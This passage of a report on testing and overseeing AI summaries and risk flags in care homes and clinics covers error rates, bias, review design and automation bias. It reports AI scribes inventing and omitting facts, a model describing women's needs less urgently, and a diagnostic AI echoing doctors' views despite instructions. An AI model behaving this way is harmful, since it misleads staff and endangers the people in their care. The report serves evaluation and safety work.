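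The 1.47 per cent figure is a share of sentences and Taylor and colleagues' 11.5 per cent is a share of notes, so the two cannot be compared directly. Asgari and colleagues' 191 fabrications come to about four for every ten notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites published hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, and *Beyond human ears* explains that some studies count only false facts while others include omissions and inconsistencies. A care home that reads "98.5 per cent accurate" in a brochure should ask the manufacturer what it counted.

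Asgari and colleagues also show why a manufacturer should retest after every change. They tried having the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note. Compared with an earlier set of instructions, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, each across 25 notes. In another series of changes, major omissions fell from 61 to none. That result is encouraging, but with only 25 notes tested, the true share of notes with a major omission could still be about one in nine. Engineers who keep adjusting a product against a small set of examples may also fit it to those examples, so it is safer to keep part of the test set hidden from them until the end.

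All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first instructions they tested came from the company's product. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may do better, but omissions are not limited to one product. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions with all six.

Asgari and colleagues found that doctors also left things out when they wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts. The doctors' notes had fewer omissions than the AI notes but slightly more unsupported content. For the invented product, the fair comparison is the handover that staff already give, so the test should mix in some summaries written by people, without telling raters which is which.

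### Errors that appear only in comparison

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still treat one group worse than another. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, tested for this using social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people. Each description had a male and a female version, identical except for words such as "Mr" and "she". Four language models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

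Google's Gemma showed significant differences between its summaries for men and women, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. From identical notes, it wrote that a man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that a woman had "subsequent health complications". It also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the text ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's by describing the person.

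The gap between men's and women's summaries came more from details the models left out than from details they made up. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. The average difference was small, with about 5 per cent more physical-health words for men. But a council decides on one person at a time, and writing "health complications" instead of "delirium" could easily make a woman's needs look less urgent.

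The study did not test whether social workers would make different decisions, and it excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence. Both Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024. Llama 3's clean result does not carry over to every task, since Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content. The finding best supports testing the exact model used in a product on the notes it will summarise.

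Ordinary rating would probably have missed the problem. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study reported possible bias in only four of 356 notes, but a doctor who reads one note about a woman cannot know what the scribe would have written about a man. The invented manufacturer could copy Rickman's method cheaply. It could change a resident's sex, first language or ethnicity in the notes, run each version several times because the output varies, and compare what the summaries leave out. It should test its measuring tools the same way. Rickman dropped one tone-scoring tool because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently.

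### Who rates the output

For the invented summary, a nurse, a care worker and a resident or relative should score the same summaries separately before discussing them. They need a written guide that defines each error, gives examples at each severity level and includes a question about what could happen if nobody noticed the error. Residents can't read one another's real notes, so the shared set has to be synthetic. Each resident can also rate summaries of their own record.

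Professions differ in what they want from a note. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists gave AI notes lower scores for succinctness than doctors did, possibly because short notes leave out details of a person's life that psychologists value. The study was small, but a test with raters from only one profession could not find such a difference.

Percentage agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose a nurse and a care worker read the same 100 summaries and each mark ten as having a serious error, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 because most summaries are obviously fine, but both marked only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In this example, kappa is 0.44.

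When reviewers disagree about an error, the manufacturer should find out why before it settles on a score. Imagine a summary that omits "slept in his chair again". The nurse grades the omission as serious because breathlessness from heart failure can stop a man lying flat. The care worker grades it as minor because the man has slept there for months. His daughter says he started the week her mother died. The manufacturer can't tell from the guide which of them is right, but the disagreement shows that the summary should have kept the sentence.

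Raters also miss errors, and the manufacturer can measure how often by planting known errors in the output. If raters find 16 of 20 planted errors and six real ones, the output probably contains seven or eight real errors in total.

### What 300 summaries can show

Suppose the raters read 300 randomly chosen summaries and find six with a serious error. The observed rate is 2 per cent, but a different 300 might have contained three or ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. Twenty-five homes with 40 residents each would produce 1,000 summaries a day, so they could expect about 7 to 43 serious errors daily.

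If the raters find no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for small panels, a product that makes ten serious errors a day would get through the test with none found about one time in 20.

| Summaries tested | Serious errors found | Plausible true rate | Serious errors a day in 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 0.7 to 4.3 per cent | 7 to 43 |
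| 300 | 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 per cent | 2 to 29 |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1 per cent | Up to 10 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to 1 |

A new version with three errors in 300 is therefore not clearly better than an old one with six. Asgari and colleagues class the likelihood of an error as "very low" if it occurs less than 1 per cent of the time, but that could still mean nine errors a day across these 25 homes.

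In the invented safety case, the manufacturer claimed that at most one summary in 1,000 omits a swallowing instruction it should contain. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 summaries of randomly chosen notes, with no such omission, to support that claim. If it knows that only one summary in ten should contain a swallowing instruction, it can get about the same support from 300 summaries that should all contain one, provided none omits it.

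These intervals account only for chance. They are reliable only if the tested summaries resemble those the product will write in use, and 300 summaries from one home with unusually careful staff do not. They also give the error rate across all residents, which may differ from the rate for a particular group. If 15 of the 300 summaries were about people who speak little English, and all 15 were sound, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 18 per cent.

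### When a second model does the rating

In one study cited by *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as raters, doctors needed about ten minutes for each summary, so reading 3,000 would take them about 500 hours. The rating model took 22 seconds, and its scores agreed well with the doctors', at 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 per cent agreement between a model and doctors on answers to patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852.

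Models and doctors agree less on whether an answer is complete than on whether it is accurate. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which used patients' questions about eye problems, a model and a senior eye doctor reached a kappa of 0.788 on accuracy but only 0.436 on completeness. Completeness is hard for people to judge too, as two doctors reached only 0.572. This weaker agreement matters for the invented summary because its most dangerous errors are omissions. Models can also give higher ratings than specialists do. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a model scored a decision aid 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than specialists did on a three-point scale.

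A second model is most useful as a filter, provided that people also read some of what it passes. Suppose it rates 10,000 invented summaries and flags 400, and people confirm serious errors in 120 of those. A manufacturer that counted only these might report an error rate of 1.2 per cent. Suppose people then read a random 300 of the 9,600 summaries that the model passed and find three more serious errors. That suggests about 96 errors among all the passed summaries, which brings the total to 216 and the rate to about 2.2 per cent. On this estimate, the model caught little more than half of the errors. The estimate is rough, because three errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 280 missed errors.

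The manufacturer should repeat the check whenever it changes either model. Ideally, it should also use a rating model from a different family, since two copies of the same model may miss the same phrase.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the AI feature runs on live data but staff don't see the output. The invented product would write and store a summary before every handover, and reviewers would later compare each summary with the notes.

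A silent trial can reveal problems that don't appear in a test set, because somebody has already cleaned and completed the test set's records. In a care home, the night worker may write up her notes after the morning handover, so the AI summary leaves out everything she saw. A tablet may lose its connection, or the home may have started using a new abbreviation last week. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a safe way to see how a model behaves when live conditions differ from those it was trained on.

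Silent running is even more useful for the falls flag. Once staff can see a flag, they may help the resident and prevent the fall, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. While the flag is hidden, the manufacturer can compare it with the falls that happen. In this invented example, if the flag had marked 45 of 60 residents who later fell, it would have found 75 per cent of them, with an interval of about 62 to 85 per cent. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London used the same reasoning for a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital ran the model on 1,052 admissions over six months and hid the predictions from clinicians.

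The results can also go into the deploying organisation's safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that ran X-ray software in shadow mode and used the findings to prepare DCB0160 documents.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what had happened to patients. No formal guidelines exist for such trials, though a project led from Adelaide is preparing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

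Hidden predictions also raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that they complicate informed consent. If the silent flag marks a resident on Monday and she breaks her hip on Wednesday, her family may ask why nobody warned the staff. The manufacturer can fairly answer that it didn't yet know whether the flag worked, but this becomes less convincing as good results accumulate. The manufacturer should decide in advance when to look at the results and what would end the silent period.

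### Small supervised pilots

Silent running can't show what staff do with the output, so a few of them have to use it, with extra safeguards in case it is wrong. The invented product might start in two homes for four weeks, where staff would keep the usual spoken handover and a senior nurse could switch the summaries off.

The DECIDE-AI guideline (2022) lists what researchers should report about this stage. It covers early, small-scale live tests of AI that supports decisions, so it fits the falls flag more closely than the summary, but most of its 27 items apply to both. Under the checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the intended patients and users, current practice, and how the AI will fit into care. They should also consider stating in the abstract how many patients and users took part, the main safety outcomes, and the human factors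 evaluated (how people worked with the system). The guideline sets no pass mark for safety, so a pilot can follow it fully and still show that a product is unsafe.

An observer in the two homes might notice problems that a test set or a silent run would not show. Care workers might be reading the summary on the stairs, the text might be too small for a tablet in a dim corridor, or staff might now say only "it's all on the screen" at the spoken handover.

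A four-week pilot in two homes would produce 2,240 summaries, far too few to measure rare harms. Based on the figures in the invented hazard log, and with none of its controls in place, the homes would expect about two unsuitable servings in those four weeks and one fatal choking in 42 years. A pilot in which nobody chokes would therefore provide almost no evidence about the risk of choking. The homes should instead count near misses, such as a wrong drink that a colleague takes off the tray, and agree before the first shift how many would end the pilot.

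## Designing human review of AI output

A pilot can show whether staff read the summaries, but the manufacturer still has to decide what staff should do with them. Staff could approve every summary before anyone uses it, compare each one with their own view, or check only the riskier ones, and the choice affects how many errors reach residents.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that remain after review:

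*errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

Suppose the 25 homes in the invented example produce 1,000 AI summaries a day, and 2 per cent contain a serious error. If staff catch 60 per cent of these 20 errors, 8 get through each day, and if they catch 30 per cent, 14 do. To reduce the number from 14 to 8 without better review, the manufacturer would have to cut the model's error rate from 2 to about 1.1 per cent.

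A lower error rate can also lower the catch rate, because people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. A reader who finds a mistake in every fifth summary keeps looking. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a senior care worker who reads one summary a day for each of 40 residents sees a serious error less than once a day. If only one summary in 1,000 omits a swallowing instruction, she has to read every summary for 25 days, on average, to see one such omission, and by then she may have stopped opening the notes. If a new model halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but staff have come to trust it and now catch only 20 per cent of the errors, eight errors a day still get through, the same number as before.

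The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. If staff wrongly alter one correct summary in 200, they introduce about five new errors a day. Staff may also notice nearly every wrong name but hardly any omissions, which a single catch rate would not show. The manufacturer should therefore measure a separate catch rate for each type of error that could seriously hurt someone.

### Five ways to divide the work

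The strictest arrangement is approval, in which nothing takes effect until a person has accepted it. The invented summary would stay hidden until a senior care worker had checked it. Approval suits output that could do serious harm straight away, because the reviewer can stop an error before anyone acts on it. However, checking daily summaries for 40 residents at two minutes each takes 80 minutes a day. In a home that can't spare the time, the senior care worker will probably accept all 40 without checking them properly.

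For a judgement, such as who is likely to fall, staff can record their own view before seeing the AI's. A nurse lists the residents she is worried about and only then sees which ones the AI has flagged. The flags can't influence her list, and each disagreement gives her a specific case to check. This makes less sense for a summary, because staff who wrote their own first would save no time. A lighter version might work, where a night worker names the two or three most important things before opening the summary.

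An AI feature can also act as a second reader of finished human work. Staff give the handover as usual, and the software compares it with the notes and lists anything staff seem to have left out. If the software misses something, the resident is no worse off than without it, unless staff have become careless because they expect it to catch omissions. The drawback is that staff still do all the work they did before.

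Reviewing only selected cases lets staff concentrate on those where an error would do most damage. Suppose the invented software picks out the 100 summaries a day whose notes mention swallowing, allergies or changed medicines, and these contain 12 of the 20 serious errors. If staff check them carefully and catch 80 per cent, about 10 serious errors a day get through in total, compared with 14 when tired staff check all 1,000 summaries and catch 30 per cent. Staff should also check a random sample of the other 900 summaries, which would otherwise go unreviewed.

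Finally, a person can supervise an automated process, watching the overall results and stopping the software if the results look wrong. This suits frequent actions that are easy to reverse, such as reminders to weigh a resident. Nobody catches an individual error before it takes effect, so the catch rate in the formula is zero, and supervision only limits how long a fault lasts. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls for the highest level of regulatory scrutiny for systems that act directly on patient data without a clinician in between.

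A product can combine these arrangements. For example, the invented record could require approval for any summary that mentions swallowing, let the nurse assess falls risk before seeing the AI's assessment, and send weighing reminders automatically.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the source material, ideally on the same screen, to find what a summary leaves out. The invented product could link each line of the summary to the note behind it and list the notes the summary did not use. The list matters more, because an omitted fact has no line to click on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more when they find it harder to verify.

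The reviewer also needs time. A care worker with 20 seconds for each summary can't read 24 hours of notes, whatever her attitude to AI. Research on whether time pressure also increases automation bias is inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

A reviewer's *competence* depends on what the output is about. A care worker who has known a resident for three years may be a better judge than a visiting nurse of whether the resident is "unsettled", but may not recognise a wrong dose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often. AMIA says that clinicians are trained in medicine, not computing, yet employers expect them to understand an algorithm well enough to override it.

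*Authority to refuse* means that an agency worker on her first shift can reject a summary without asking the manager's permission. She also needs *an easy way to do it*. If accepting takes one tap and rejecting means filling in six boxes, some staff will accept summaries they doubt. Rejecting should be as quick as accepting, and any request for a reason can wait until after the handover.

### How Article 14 of the EU AI Act compares

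Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires deploying organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

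The two articles cover competence and authority well. Neither mentions time, although "support" could reasonably include it. Article 14 does not state that the overseer must see the source material, and a provider could argue that a good explanation is enough to interpret the output. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

AMIA cites Article 14 in its definition of human oversight but asks for more, including clinical validation, monitoring after launch, and explanations reviewed by people, "not exclusively a secondary AI". It argues that a clinician's check can't be sufficient when the clinician has so little information during one encounter.

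Article 14 would probably not cover the invented summary as a handover tool. The manufacturer could still use the article as a checklist if it added time, source material and a measured catch rate to the list.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

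*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. If these figures average all six cases, the gaps were presumably larger on the three cases where the advice contained errors.

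These doctors had roughly the awareness of AI's limits that Article 14 calls for, and the errors still affected them. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the advice.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the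 figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Zwaan and colleagues object that Qazi's trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A mistaken referral letter might have misled the same doctors just as badly. The trial cannot rule this out. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists only two groups, both with ChatGPT, so no doctor received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

Whether the result counts as automation bias depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis despite case details that contradicted it arguably did this. But if the term implies that people believe output because it comes from a machine, the trial doesn't establish automation bias.

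The objection changes little about the size of the problem for anyone designing a review step. If care workers accept a summary that omits a swallowing instruction, the resident is in the same danger whether or not they would have believed a colleague who made the same mistake. But the right remedy depends on the cause. A warning about the machine may help if people trust machines too much, but if they would believe any plausible error, they probably need to see the original notes before they read the summary. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving another group of doctors the same errors under a colleague's name.

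Both experiments also used far more errors than a usable product would make. Errors appeared in half of the cases in Qazi's flawed-advice group and in 12 of 40 in Dratsch's, so the results can't show how alert people stay when 2 per cent of output is wrong. Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who did and did not receive a chatbot's assessment of their patients, and found no detectable difference. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the comparison doesn't show what proportion of errors doctors would catch.

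### Warnings about particular answers

Qazi's group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other showed an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

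The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or very small. Because the doctors saw both cues together, we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it pointed to particular cases, whereas the test score was the same for all six.

A traffic light can also do harm if the models behind it miss an error. Suppose the invented summaries contain 20 serious errors a day, and the rating models mark ten of them amber and ten green. Without lights, staff would catch 12 of the 20. With lights, they check the amber summaries closely and catch eight of those ten errors, but they check the green ones less carefully and catch only two, so the total falls to ten. A manufacturer that adds warnings should therefore measure how many errors staff catch in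 output that carries no warning.

### Explanations, and who answers first

Another common proposal is to show reviewers the AI's reasoning so that they can spot a bad argument. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026.

The members of the public looked at 12 photographs and tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. When it was right, adding a written explanation from a language model raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. Because the AI was usually right, people given explanations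 improved more on average, so a manufacturer that measured only overall accuracy would have considered the explanations a success even though they made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Wrong suggestions barely affected their accuracy, and *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports this as clinicians catching the AI's mistakes. But without AI, the doctors' first answer was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time. Wrong suggestions could not have lowered that figure much, so the result is weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice.

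Doctors gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). One benefit of the explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Medical students, who took the same test, deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. The study included nobody in the position of a care worker, who has less medical training than either group but knows the resident.

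Xu and colleagues also had some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but more of the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the AI's answer came with a written explanation. The measure is crude, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions and might have got those cases wrong anyway. Xu nevertheless argues, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that people tend to become more deferential when they see the AI's recommendation first.

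Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported different results in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy US doctors each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The doctors scored an average of 75 per cent with conventional resources such as Google and medical references, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85 per cent when the AI went first.

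The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on.

The trials' results can be reconciled. Everett's trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so doctors who followed it usually improved. An arrangement that makes people follow advice more closely will raise their average score while the advice is good, but lower their scores in the cases where it is wrong. Even in Everett's trial, scores on those decisions fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after doctors read the second opinion.

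Everett and colleagues also found that a person can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the AI had been shown the doctor's answers, and 3 per cent when it answered first. The AI had been told to disregard the doctor's answers. A nurse who types "I'm not worried about Mr Hill" and then asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. If the person answers first, the software should withhold her answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

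These findings concern how well people use AI advice, not whether the advice is worth having. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), reviews published that year generally found that doctors with a language model did better than doctors without one on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied and the risk of bias was substantial.

### A division of work tested on patients

The best evidence on dividing work between people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the usual system, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that system or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas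 on the images.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some of these grow quickly after the scan, but radiologists could have found others on it. The final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

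The 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline was not statistically significant, and the true effect could lie anywhere between a 35 per cent fall and an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new system "non-inferior", or not unacceptably worse, if this whole range was below a 20 per cent rise, so it passed by a small margin.

Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not raise the false-alarm rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave earlier results from the trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent. When the final results appeared, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to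 have reported results.

In MASAI, unlike the laboratory trials, researchers changed who did what and then waited to find out which cancers the whole system had missed. A care software manufacturer could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could have staff read every summary at handover, send the riskiest for a second check against the notes, and later audit a random sample of records for anything both readers missed.

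A radiologist reading a mammogram sees the original image, to which the AI only adds a score and some marks, whereas a care worker reading a summary sees what the model included. Single reading of a summary is therefore a much weaker check than single reading of a mammogram, unless the care worker also opens the notes. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence for leaving low-risk output unread.

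### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Review works only if people feel able to disagree with the output. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes Shared CAIRE, a University of York project that gave experienced NHS clinicians simulated AI support they could disagree with. Each clinician held three consultations with actors playing patients, and in each had to make a decision, such as whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin or advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. Researchers imitated the AI behind the scenes and tested six forms of support, which varied in how much information and direction they gave.

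The clinicians and the actors both worried about what would happen if the AI and the clinician disagreed, and both expected the clinician to be liable regardless. The researchers concluded that clinicians must keep their autonomy, and they questioned whether an AI that recommends a treatment should be the default. An AI can instead present relevant information and let the clinician form a view, which leaves less room for disagreement.

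These were simulations with actors, and a real patient who had just read an AI's advice to avoid surgery might react differently. The shared worry is still a good reason to decide how to handle disagreements before the product goes live. In the invented falls flag example, a nurse could dismiss the flag in one tap, the software could record both the flag and her decision, and the home could name a colleague for her to ask when she is unsure.

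If managers use the record only to look at dismissed flags after a fall, nurses will learn that accepting every flag is safer for them, and residents may lose freedom as a result. For example, staff might insist on going with a man who likes to walk in the garden by himself. Managers should therefore also look at some accepted flags and ask whether the extra precautions were necessary.

### Design rules, and where the evidence stops

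The table gives the rules that follow from these studies, with the people and tasks behind each one.

| Rule | Evidence | Who took part, and in what |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the catch rate, even if reviewers have had training | Errors lowered the scores of AI-trained doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Doctors; written cases |
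| For judgements, have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer | Xu and colleagues found more deference when the AI went first; Everett and colleagues found no overall difference in scores | Doctors and the public; photographs and written cases |
| Keep the person's answer from the model until it has given its own | Everett and colleagues found that the AI echoed doctors | Doctors; 58 written cases |
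| Test whether explanations help people catch errors | Xu and colleagues found that they made the public worse at it | Doctors and the public; photographs |
| Attach warnings to particular outputs, and check what staff miss when there is no warning | Scores rose in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*; the check is a precaution | Doctors; written cases |
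| Give extra review to the riskiest output | Gommers and colleagues found more cancers detected and no unacceptable rise in those missed | Radiologists; real screening |
| Decide in advance how to handle disagreement | Lawton and colleagues found that clinicians and actors shared this worry | Clinicians and actors; simulated consultations |

Only the rule about extra review comes from a trial with real patients. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases, in which the doctor receives all the information at once. None of the trials here tested care workers or social workers, and none required people to find what a summary had left out. All seven rules are therefore reasonable starting points for the invented product, but the manufacturer still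 has to test them.

The manufacturer could start in the two pilot homes by planting serious errors in 60 of their 2,240 summaries, fewer than 3 per cent, to keep errors fairly rare. A nurse would hold the correct versions and step in before anyone acted on a planted error. Staff would know that the test was under way but not which summaries it affected. If they caught 36 of the 60, the catch rate would be 60 per cent, with an interval of about 47 to 71 per cent. With 20 serious errors a day across the 25 homes, about 6 to 11 would then get through. The true number may be higher, because people who know about the test look harder than on an ordinary night.

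## How staff review AI output in daily work

Unlike the nurse in the planned test, staff in routine use have no correct version of each summary to check against. They decide for themselves how carefully to read. Social work provides evidence of what they do in practice, because councils adopted AI scribes early. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using the same AI scribe in 2025.

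### From two minutes to line by line

Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The institute studied scribes at 17 councils in England and Scotland and published the results in February 2026. Most of its 39 interviews were with social workers who had used a scribe, and the rest were with senior managers and experts from industry and universities. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, describes the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a seminar on children's social care.

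The social workers were enthusiastic. Some said a scribe had halved the time they spent on documents, although others saved only two or three minutes now and then. People described working close to nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to message children about their day at school, when previously she had managed only the contact the law required. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type.

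Staff checked the AI scribe's drafts in very different ways. Some spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that the scribe saved them no time. Managers and suppliers all expected a human in the loop, but Bruff found very little agreement about what that person should do.

Hours saved is therefore a bad measure of success, because a council that relies on it will rate staff who read the output in two minutes above those who read it carefully. Yet most councils' evaluations focused on efficiency, partly because they had bought the scribes to relieve staff shortages. A few examined the quality of records and asked people with experience of care what they thought. Others wanted to do the same but could not afford it. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing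 new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

Social workers described errors ranging from misspelt names to a report of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. In that case, the social worker removed the error before the note reached the council's system. One draft covered the weather and someone's pets when the important matter was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. Another social worker called the language her scribe used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

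Staff felt confident of catching such errors, so none told the researchers that errors were getting into their own records. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The most likely explanation for this mismatch is that staff miss some errors without knowing it.

The study doesn't show how often AI scribes make errors or how often staff catch them, because interviewees could report only the errors that somebody noticed, and the researchers did not compare notes with recordings. Parker calls the sample small-scale. The interviewees had also chosen, or at least agreed, to use scribes, and the products have probably changed since 2025. The study is still good evidence that checking varies widely, because even a small sample can show that.

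Suppliers have their own evidence. Beam, which makes the scribe Magic Notes, commissioned research in which adult social care staff reported less time on records and better direct work, but also some concerns about accuracy (Community Care, *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*). Kingston Council receives a weekly digest of staff feedback that helps it and Beam adjust the templates (Local Government Association, *Kingston Council*). Parker acknowledges that some specialist suppliers evaluate their product with every council that uses it, and that a scribe's notes may be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. These are reasonable points, but user feedback has the same blind spot as interviews.

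Dumfries and Galloway Council has introduced Magic Notes fairly carefully. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS seminar that he made training compulsory and use voluntary. The council trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly. Each user must edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the record. Managers then check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. The managers' check could catch stock phrases but would probably catch few omissions or inventions. A note that reads as though a person wrote it may even get less scrutiny.

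### What carers think of the check

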